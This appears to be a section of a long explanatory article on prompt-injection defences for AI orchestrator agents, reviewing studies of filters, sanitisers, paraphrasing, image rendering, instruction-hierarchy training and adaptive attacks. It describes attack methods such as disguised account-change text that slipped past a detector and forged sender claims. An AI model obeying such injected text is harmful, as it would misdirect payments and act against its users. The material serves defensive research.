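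Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, offers a simple way to decide which powers an agent should give up. It considers whether an agent can

- process untrusted input,
- access sensitive systems or private data, and
- change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these abilities in a session. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as a person's approval.

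By this rule, the assistant that answers the lamp maker needs supervision, because it reads an outsider's email, searches private mail and sends a reply. A research agent that reads the web but has no private data doesn't need supervision. An orchestrator that reads a worker's summary of a webpage also processes untrusted input, so the shop can't satisfy the rule just by having another agent do the browsing.

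The rule is easy to apply, but it is less strict than Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle that untrusted input must never be able to trigger a consequential action. An agent without access to private data can still do harm if it reads strangers' messages and can change something. For example, it could post an attacker's text on the shop's public website.

An orchestrator that refuses one action can still complete other parts of the request. When a policy blocks an action, FIDES notifies the orchestrator, which can try another approach or explain the problem. For the to-do list, the orchestrator could pay the invoice, message the warehouse, and show the manager the item about Nadia without reading it. The manager could then write a more specific request. This seems the best result for this list, but an assistant that returned half of every list would soon create more work than it saved.

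Narisetty and colleagues argue in their June 2026 review that nobody has a principled account of which tasks that depend on untrusted text can be secured, and they call this the deepest open problem in the area. Their example of such a task is an assistant that reads an email and adds a meeting to the calendar if the email asks for one. They work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents, and the review has not been through peer review.

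That example is one of the easier cases, and Costa and colleagues had already worked through a very similar one. The orchestrator receives only a yes or no on whether there is a meeting request, and the details go into the calendar as an opaque variable. An attacker can cause a false appointment but can't make the assistant do anything else. Whether this is secure enough depends on what a false appointment could lead to. For a security alert, the same yes or no might decide whether anyone investigates an intrusion.

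The work on FIDES identifies what information the orchestrator needs to complete a task and limits how much an outsider can convey. However, it doesn't determine which decisions an outsider may safely influence, and it can't make the item about Nadia safer to read.

### Use in real products

Companies can't easily add CaMeL or FIDES to an agent they already have. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL requires rewriting the agent and FIDES requires its own planner, while Progent can run as a separate layer between an unmodified agent and its tools. Costa and colleagues published code and a tutorial for FIDES but had not optimised it for speed, and each question to the quarantined model adds another turn.

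Some products use related designs. Archestra's platform lets an orchestrator ask a quarantined model multiple-choice questions. Narisetty and colleagues also mention a deployed form of FIDES, without naming the product, and warn that it treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but an agent that read a lot of it would quickly lose its powers.

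Even complete labels can be wrong from the start, because CaMeL and FIDES both normally treat whatever the user types as trusted. If the manager copies a paragraph from a supplier's email into the request, they treat the supplier's words as if the manager had written them.

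## Filters, rewriting and model training applied to the text itself

If the orchestrator has to read the item about Nadia, an outsider's words reach the model that has the powers. Policy checks can still limit what the orchestrator does next. The remaining defences work on the text before the orchestrator reads it, or on the orchestrator itself.

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her lamp arrived with a cracked base, but her message also contains a paragraph telling the shop's AI system to refund two other people's orders. A defence might delete that paragraph, reword it, mark it as untrusted, or rely on the orchestrator to ignore it. All of these let the orchestrator still learn about the cracked base and anything else the shop's designers didn't foresee, and they are fairly easy to add to an existing agent. But they all depend on a model judging text correctly, so they can fail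 in ways that a typed channel can't.

Researchers have mostly tested filters, rewriting and model training on a single agent that reads the results of its own tools. An orchestrator that receives a worker's report is in much the same position, except that the worker may already have reworded the text that came from outside.

### Detectors and sanitisers

A detector is usually a small language model trained on examples of injections and harmless text. It scores each piece of text, and the software removes whatever scores too high. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors called PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI. Their software split every tool result into sentences and deleted those the detector flagged. In the customer's message, it would ideally delete the paragraph about other people's orders and keep the rest.

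Some detectors also delete a lot of text that the agent needs. With no attack under way, PIGuard reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 66.7% to 43.9%. The more capable DeepSeek-v4-Pro fell further, from 89.5% to 54.4%. A classifier that scores one sentence at a time has little to distinguish a customer's instruction, such as "please send a new one by Saturday", from an attack.

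A sanitiser is a language model that receives the user's request along with the tool result and returns the result without any injected instructions. Access to the request lets it keep instructions that belong to the task. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, built one at ServiceNow by prompting an ordinary model. With GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, it reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks from 57.7% to 0%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. The researchers examined nine tasks that repeatedly failed with the sanitiser. They found that it had deleted necessary content in only two, and attributed the other seven failures to mistakes by the agent.

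The sanitiser has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can try to deceive it too. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried this on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using a stronger attack only where the previous one had failed. Texts that disguised the instruction as trustworthy background information succeeded 12.5% of the time. An attacker model that had information about the defence and revised its text over ten rounds raised the total to 30.0%.

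The same attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time against PromptArmor, a published method that shares its name with the security company. PromptArmor removes passages it finds suspicious, while the sanitiser rewrites the whole result. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think this makes the sanitiser less dependent on recognising particular phrases.

### Paraphrasing and marking

A paraphraser restates the whole text in neutral language, without trying to find the injection. The aim is to weaken any command the text contains. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, tested this on planted passages that read like ordinary professional writing. In one test, a document described an investment fund as medium-high risk, but a planted passage in the style of an analyst's comment argued that the risk was low. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the risk as low when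 it read the original text and as medium-high when it read a paraphrase.

The table shows how often such passages changed the agent's conclusion.

| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Mark the document as untrusted | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Repeat the task after the document | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Block documents that the classifier Llama Guard 4 flags | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |
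| Paraphrase the document | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

Paraphrasing worked best on all three models, and the agents also completed more of their tasks with it. But Pai tested small models on synthetic documents, with at most 90 trials per figure, and did not adapt the attacks to the defences. Financial documents remained the most vulnerable for Claude and Llama, perhaps because a firm recommendation is normal in them and remains after a neutral rewrite.

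A worker's summary is a kind of paraphrase, but it doesn't seem to protect reliably against injections, as Hagag and colleagues found in shared coding tasks. A summary is supposed to preserve important content, so it may also preserve a convincing injection that looks important.

In marking, often called spotlighting, the software puts markers around the untrusted text without changing it, and the orchestrator is instructed never to obey anything between them. A related method repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

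The wording of the warning seems to matter a great deal. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested command-line agents. On a subset of cases chosen because attacks often succeeded, stronger safety instructions in the prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Guard classifiers designed for chat reduced it only to about 44%. However, the stronger instructions made some models noticeably worse at their tasks.

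### Showing the text as a picture

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, September 2026) describes a defence that gives the model all untrusted text as a picture of black letters on a white background. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay as text. Models learn to follow instructions mainly from written examples, and they learn to describe pictures or answer questions about them, so a model should be less likely to follow an instruction that appears in a picture.

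To test this, the researchers gave six models two contradictory instructions at once, one as text and one as a picture. The models followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often. But when the picture contained the only instruction, they nearly always followed it. The defence therefore relies on the models following the text over the picture when the two conflict.

This preference seems to come from training. Before its developers taught it to follow instructions, the open model Qwen3.5-9B followed 2.4% of injections in text and none in pictures. Afterwards it followed 69.0% in text but only 4.8% in pictures. When Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trained three other models on harmless instructions shown as pictures, the success rate of injections in pictures rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers who train models to operate a computer from screenshots could therefore weaken this defence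 without meaning to.

The picture also has to be legible. Customer-service agents' task completion rates were at most 2.1 percentage points lower with pictures than with text. In a bug-fixing test, one model did equally well with both, but two others had success rates 9 and 10 percentage points lower with pictures, since a single misread character can spoil a change to the code. The cost per task never more than doubled. The method gives no protection when the outsider's content is already a picture, such as a scanned invoice.

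### Training the orchestrator to rank its sources

Developers can also train the model to prioritize instructions by their source. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ranking, known as the instruction hierarchy. The developer's system instructions come first, then the user's, then any instructions in outside content.

One way to train a model to ignore injected instructions is preference optimisation. The developer collects requests whose accompanying data contains an injection. For each request, they pair a response that does what the user asked with one that obeys the injection. Training then makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The trained model strongly tends to ignore injections, but it may still obey some.

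Workers' reports are hard to place in this ranking because they contain outside content, which belongs at the bottom, but the orchestrator has to act on them. The sensible rule is to accept facts from a report and refuse instructions. This works for the paragraph about other people's orders, which contains a request for something the manager never asked for, but it doesn't help the orchestrator decide which facts to believe.

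### Checking a worker when it hands back its result

In an orchestrator system, unlike with a lone agent, the controller can also hold a finished worker's report and have another model check it before the orchestrator reads anything. The check can cover the worker's actions as well as its words.

Checking a worker's actions would help in cases like the one where the worker summarised a webpage correctly but also deleted a file. The summary gave no reason for suspicion, but a log of the worker's actions would show the deletion. A model that doesn't read outside text, like the one that checks actions in Claude Code, could review the whole log when the worker returns its report. But this check comes too late to prevent the deletion, and it can't show whether the report is true.

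A checker that also reads the worker's sources can compare the report with them and could notice, for example, that the report recommends a payment the user never mentioned. But this exposes the checker to the hostile text too. The attacker then has to deceive two models instead of one, which is probably harder, though not by as much as it sounds if both models have had similar training.

The designer must also decide what happens when the check finds a problem. Discarding the report is safest, but the orchestrator then loses the worker's legitimate findings and may assign the job again. Attaching a warning keeps the findings but may have little effect. The orchestrators in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* usually ignored such warnings when they came from other workers.

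### How the defences hold up when the attacker adapts

Researchers often test these defences with a fixed list of attack texts, but a real attacker can try something else when the first attempt fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods that included automated search and human experts. According to Ma and colleagues, the attackers, who knew exactly how each defence worked and had ample resources, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences based on prompts or filters. Nasr and colleagues also tested trained models, but no defences that restrict an agent's actions.

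It shows that a determined expert can break these defences, but it doesn't show how easily an ordinary attacker could. Ma and colleagues therefore tested an attack that takes much less effort. A language model writes an injection, is told only how many times it worked, and writes a better one, for six rounds in all. It isn't told which defence the agent uses or what the user will ask. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks.

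| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the revised attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder before each tool result | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Marking | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter, a sanitiser | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |

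The revised attack did slightly worse than the fixed one against defences that were already weak, because the researchers required every revised text to be new, and its subtler wording was less effective than a blunt command that nothing had filtered out. It did much better against the defences that had looked strong. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, while reducing the number of tasks the agent completed by about a third, but it let through more than a quarter of the revised attacks.

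In one attack on PIGuard, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. The fixed injection was an order addressed to the AI system, and PIGuard deleted it. The revised injection looked like part of an ordinary bill and said that the payee's account had changed. It contained no order for PIGuard to detect, so the agent read it and paid the attacker.

Doubling the number of rounds to 12 raised the success rate against PIGuard to only 30.8%. Telling the attacker how PIGuard had scored each text lowered the rate to 23.4%, apparently because the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that were less persuasive to the agent.

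Training PIGuard on the new attacks would probably stop many of them. But Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could then run the same six rounds against the improved version. The same would be true after any further retraining.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues put far more effort into attacking their picture defence. Seven experts spent 144 hours on it, at a cost of about $20,000, and two automated methods searched for further attacks. The researchers then tried every attack text they found on all six models, in both forms, and counted the defence as having failed a test case if any text worked.

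| Model | Fixed attacks, text | All attacks found, text | All attacks found, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 100% | 97.8% |

The figures for fixed attacks cover more kinds of task than the others, which cover only banking. Even so, the picture defence held up well for Claude Haiku 4.5 and failed completely for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The percentages suggest that most models faced about 42 test cases, so the small improvements for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 may each reflect a single case.

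### Requests that leave the action open

How well a filter works also depends on how much the user's request leaves to the outside text. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three classes and tested the revised attack on each, again with GPT-4o-mini.

| What the request specifies | Example | No defence | PIGuard | DataFilter | ProtectAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action and its details | Change my address to the one given here | 32.3% | 17.3% | 20.5% | 3.9% |
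| The action, but not all its details | Pay the bill in this file | 60.5% | 31.1% | 38.2% | 18.5% |
| Neither | Do all the tasks on my to-do list | 79.2% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 45.8% |

ProtectAI looks like the strongest of the three filters when the request is fully specified, but the attack succeeded nearly twelve times as often against it when the request left the action open. In the open case, the user has asked the agent to do whatever the text says, so the attacker's task only has to resemble the other tasks on the list and doesn't need a sentence that looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

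The last row covers only 24 test cases from four user tasks, so its exact values are unreliable. The pattern reappeared in two of the three areas of the more open-ended AgentDyn benchmark. In the third area, daily life, most attacks on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded regardless of what the request specified. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agent took similar steps for every task in that area and so encountered the injections equally often.

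An orchestrator usually has to read prose because the manager's request leaves the action open, so the bottom row best describes its situation. Three defences that restrict an agent's actions kept the attack's success rate to about 10% or less in every class, but this is partly because they often permit no consequential action when a request leaves the action open.

### False facts in place of orders

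The bill with the changed account number shows that an attack need not contain an instruction. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) therefore define prompt injection as outside text, whatever its wording, that is meant to influence a decision its source has no right to make. They call the result task tampering, because the agent carries out the user's task but gets part of it wrong in the attacker's favour.

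In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and says that the platform's order record determines the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives reasons for paying $1,074.99. Issuing a refund is part of the agent's job, so neither the tool nor the recipient looks wrong.

The buyer can ask for the higher amount directly, invent a policy that adds repair costs, claim that the amount in the record leaves something out, or state that the platform has authorised more. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues wrote 1,343 attacks of these and similar kinds for 90 cases and tried them on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. The table shows the average success rate for four kinds of attack. The last defence uses a language model to detect and remove injected instructions.

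| Defence | A direct request | A false rule | A false reading of a real figure | A false statement of fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 21.2% | 12.4% | 18.6% |
| Marking | 12.7% | 19.0% | 11.5% | 18.9% |
| Repeating the user's request | 6.3% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 15.8% |
| Detection and removal | 2.4% | 5.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% |

In runs with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, detection and removal fully eliminated 78% to 85% of the direct requests but only 26% to 34% of the false facts and readings. The models also tended to miss false facts. Among the attacks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted, it was most likely to point out the manipulation when the text made a direct request.

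A forged sender is a false fact of this kind. A message to the shop might claim to come from the manager and say that the customer in the last email should get a full refund. A filter is unlikely to delete this claim, because managers do send such messages. The controller can solve this problem by taking the sender's identity from the login system and showing it to the orchestrator separately, but it can't do the same for every claim a stranger might make.

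Many false claims aren't injections under this definition. A customer is entitled to tell the shop what happened to her lamp, so if she lies about the cracked base, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues would call it misinformation. The orchestrator would need independent evidence, such as a photograph, to detect the lie. Their benchmark is easier than real life in one respect, because every request specifies which source settles the question. If a manager just asks the orchestrator to deal with a complaint, it has to work out which source to rely on.

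*On Task, Off Track* examines attacks whose injected instructions ask for something close to the right answer. Suppose a user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. A model that has learned to reject distractions may still accept an injection that asks for the same announcement with an 11 a.m. start, because it doesn't obviously abandon the task the way an instruction to print a meaningless word does.

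Gong and colleagues gave each attack three attempts per task, using three different instructions written in advance. On tasks such as answering questions from a document, they compared instructions asking for a slightly wrong answer with unrelated instructions from an existing benchmark. The instructions asking for a slightly wrong answer succeeded more often against all seven models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. Their success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection, was 36.7%, compared with 3.2% for the unrelated instructions.

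Some of these wrong answers would do little harm, such as a payment scheduled one day late. The model that wrote the attacks also had the user's request and a correct answer, which an outside attacker usually wouldn't have. But the large difference for Meta-SecAlign-70B suggests that it had mainly learned to stay on the subject. An orchestrator that did the same would reject a report containing an instruction to refund other people's orders, but might accept one with an error in the refund for the cracked lamp.

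### Whether a better model can close the gap

Sahar Abdelnabi, who led the work on the LLMail-Inject challenge, and Eugene Bagdasarian published a pessimistic paper in May 2026, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues cite it for the point that when an agent makes a decision, it may have no way to verify the context that would show whether a source has overstepped.

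A simple case shows why this could be a permanent limit. Two customers send the shop the same message, saying that the manager promised them a full refund on the phone. One is telling the truth and the other isn't. If the orchestrator receives identical text in both cases and nothing else, it has to treat them alike. Let *p* be the probability that it pays. Then

P(pays the liar) + P(refuses the honest customer) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

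A more cautious orchestrator acts on fewer deceptive messages from its workers but also rejects more honest ones. Greater intelligence or experience can't remove this tradeoff. Only further information about a message can help, such as a note from a trusted source.

The best reply is that most of the failures in these experiments were of a different kind. In every task-tampering case, the request named the source that settled the question, and the agent could consult it. An ideal reader would have fallen for none of these attacks, even without a defence, so the average success rate of 17.0% consists of mistakes that developers can train models to make less often. They already seem to be doing so. Claude Sonnet 4 fell for 20.6% of these attacks and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 11.1%. Repeating the user's request after each tool result reduced the newer model's rate to 4.7%, which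 suggests that it can often follow the right source when reminded.

The results from *Render Before Reading* also support optimism. Attacks that succeeded in 97.6% of cases against the small Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 14.3% against Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 show a similar difference. This comparison may slightly overstate the larger models' resistance, because each attack method targeted only four of the models, and some were tested on texts written for others. But no filter produced an improvement this large without also making the agent worse at its job. The more capable models also completed more of their tasks.

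Sceptics can point out that a low attack success rate often reflects the attacker more than the model. AutoDojo attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, even after six rounds of revision. The 97.6% success rate against the same model came after experts and automated searches had worked on it for much longer, on a narrower set of tasks and with many attempts at each. The 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 might also rise with another 144 hours of work.

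General ability may not bring much resistance to injection by itself, either. Across the 19 models in *INFUSE*, many of them a year or more old, scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning correlated only weakly with the attack success rate (−0.28). Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Dziemian and colleagues in which attackers compromised all 13 models they tried, including some of the most advanced. If resistance comes mainly from deliberate training, it will tend to be strongest against the kinds of attack developers anticipated.

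The two sides also disagree about how secure an orchestrator needs to be. One side argues that it should only have to match the person it replaces, because a demand for perfect security would rule out the person as well. Shops already let clerks read strangers' messages and issue refunds, although strangers sometimes deceive them. Given how badly people did in the studies of human approval, a current model may well read more carefully than a busy manager at the end of the day.

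A fraudster who deceives one clerk doesn't learn how to deceive every other clerk, but thousands of shops may use the same model. An attacker can practise on a private copy of the product, where failed attempts alert nobody, and then send the attack that works to every shop. Even a rare failure could cause large losses if an attacker can reproduce it at will.

The cost of a successful attack depends on what the orchestrator can do after reading the text. Suppose one hostile message in a hundred succeeds. If the orchestrator can only refund the price of a €40 lamp to the card that paid for it, each hostile message costs the shop 40 cents on average, and the attacker has to buy a lamp first. If the orchestrator can send any amount to any account, a success rate of one in a hundred is far too high.
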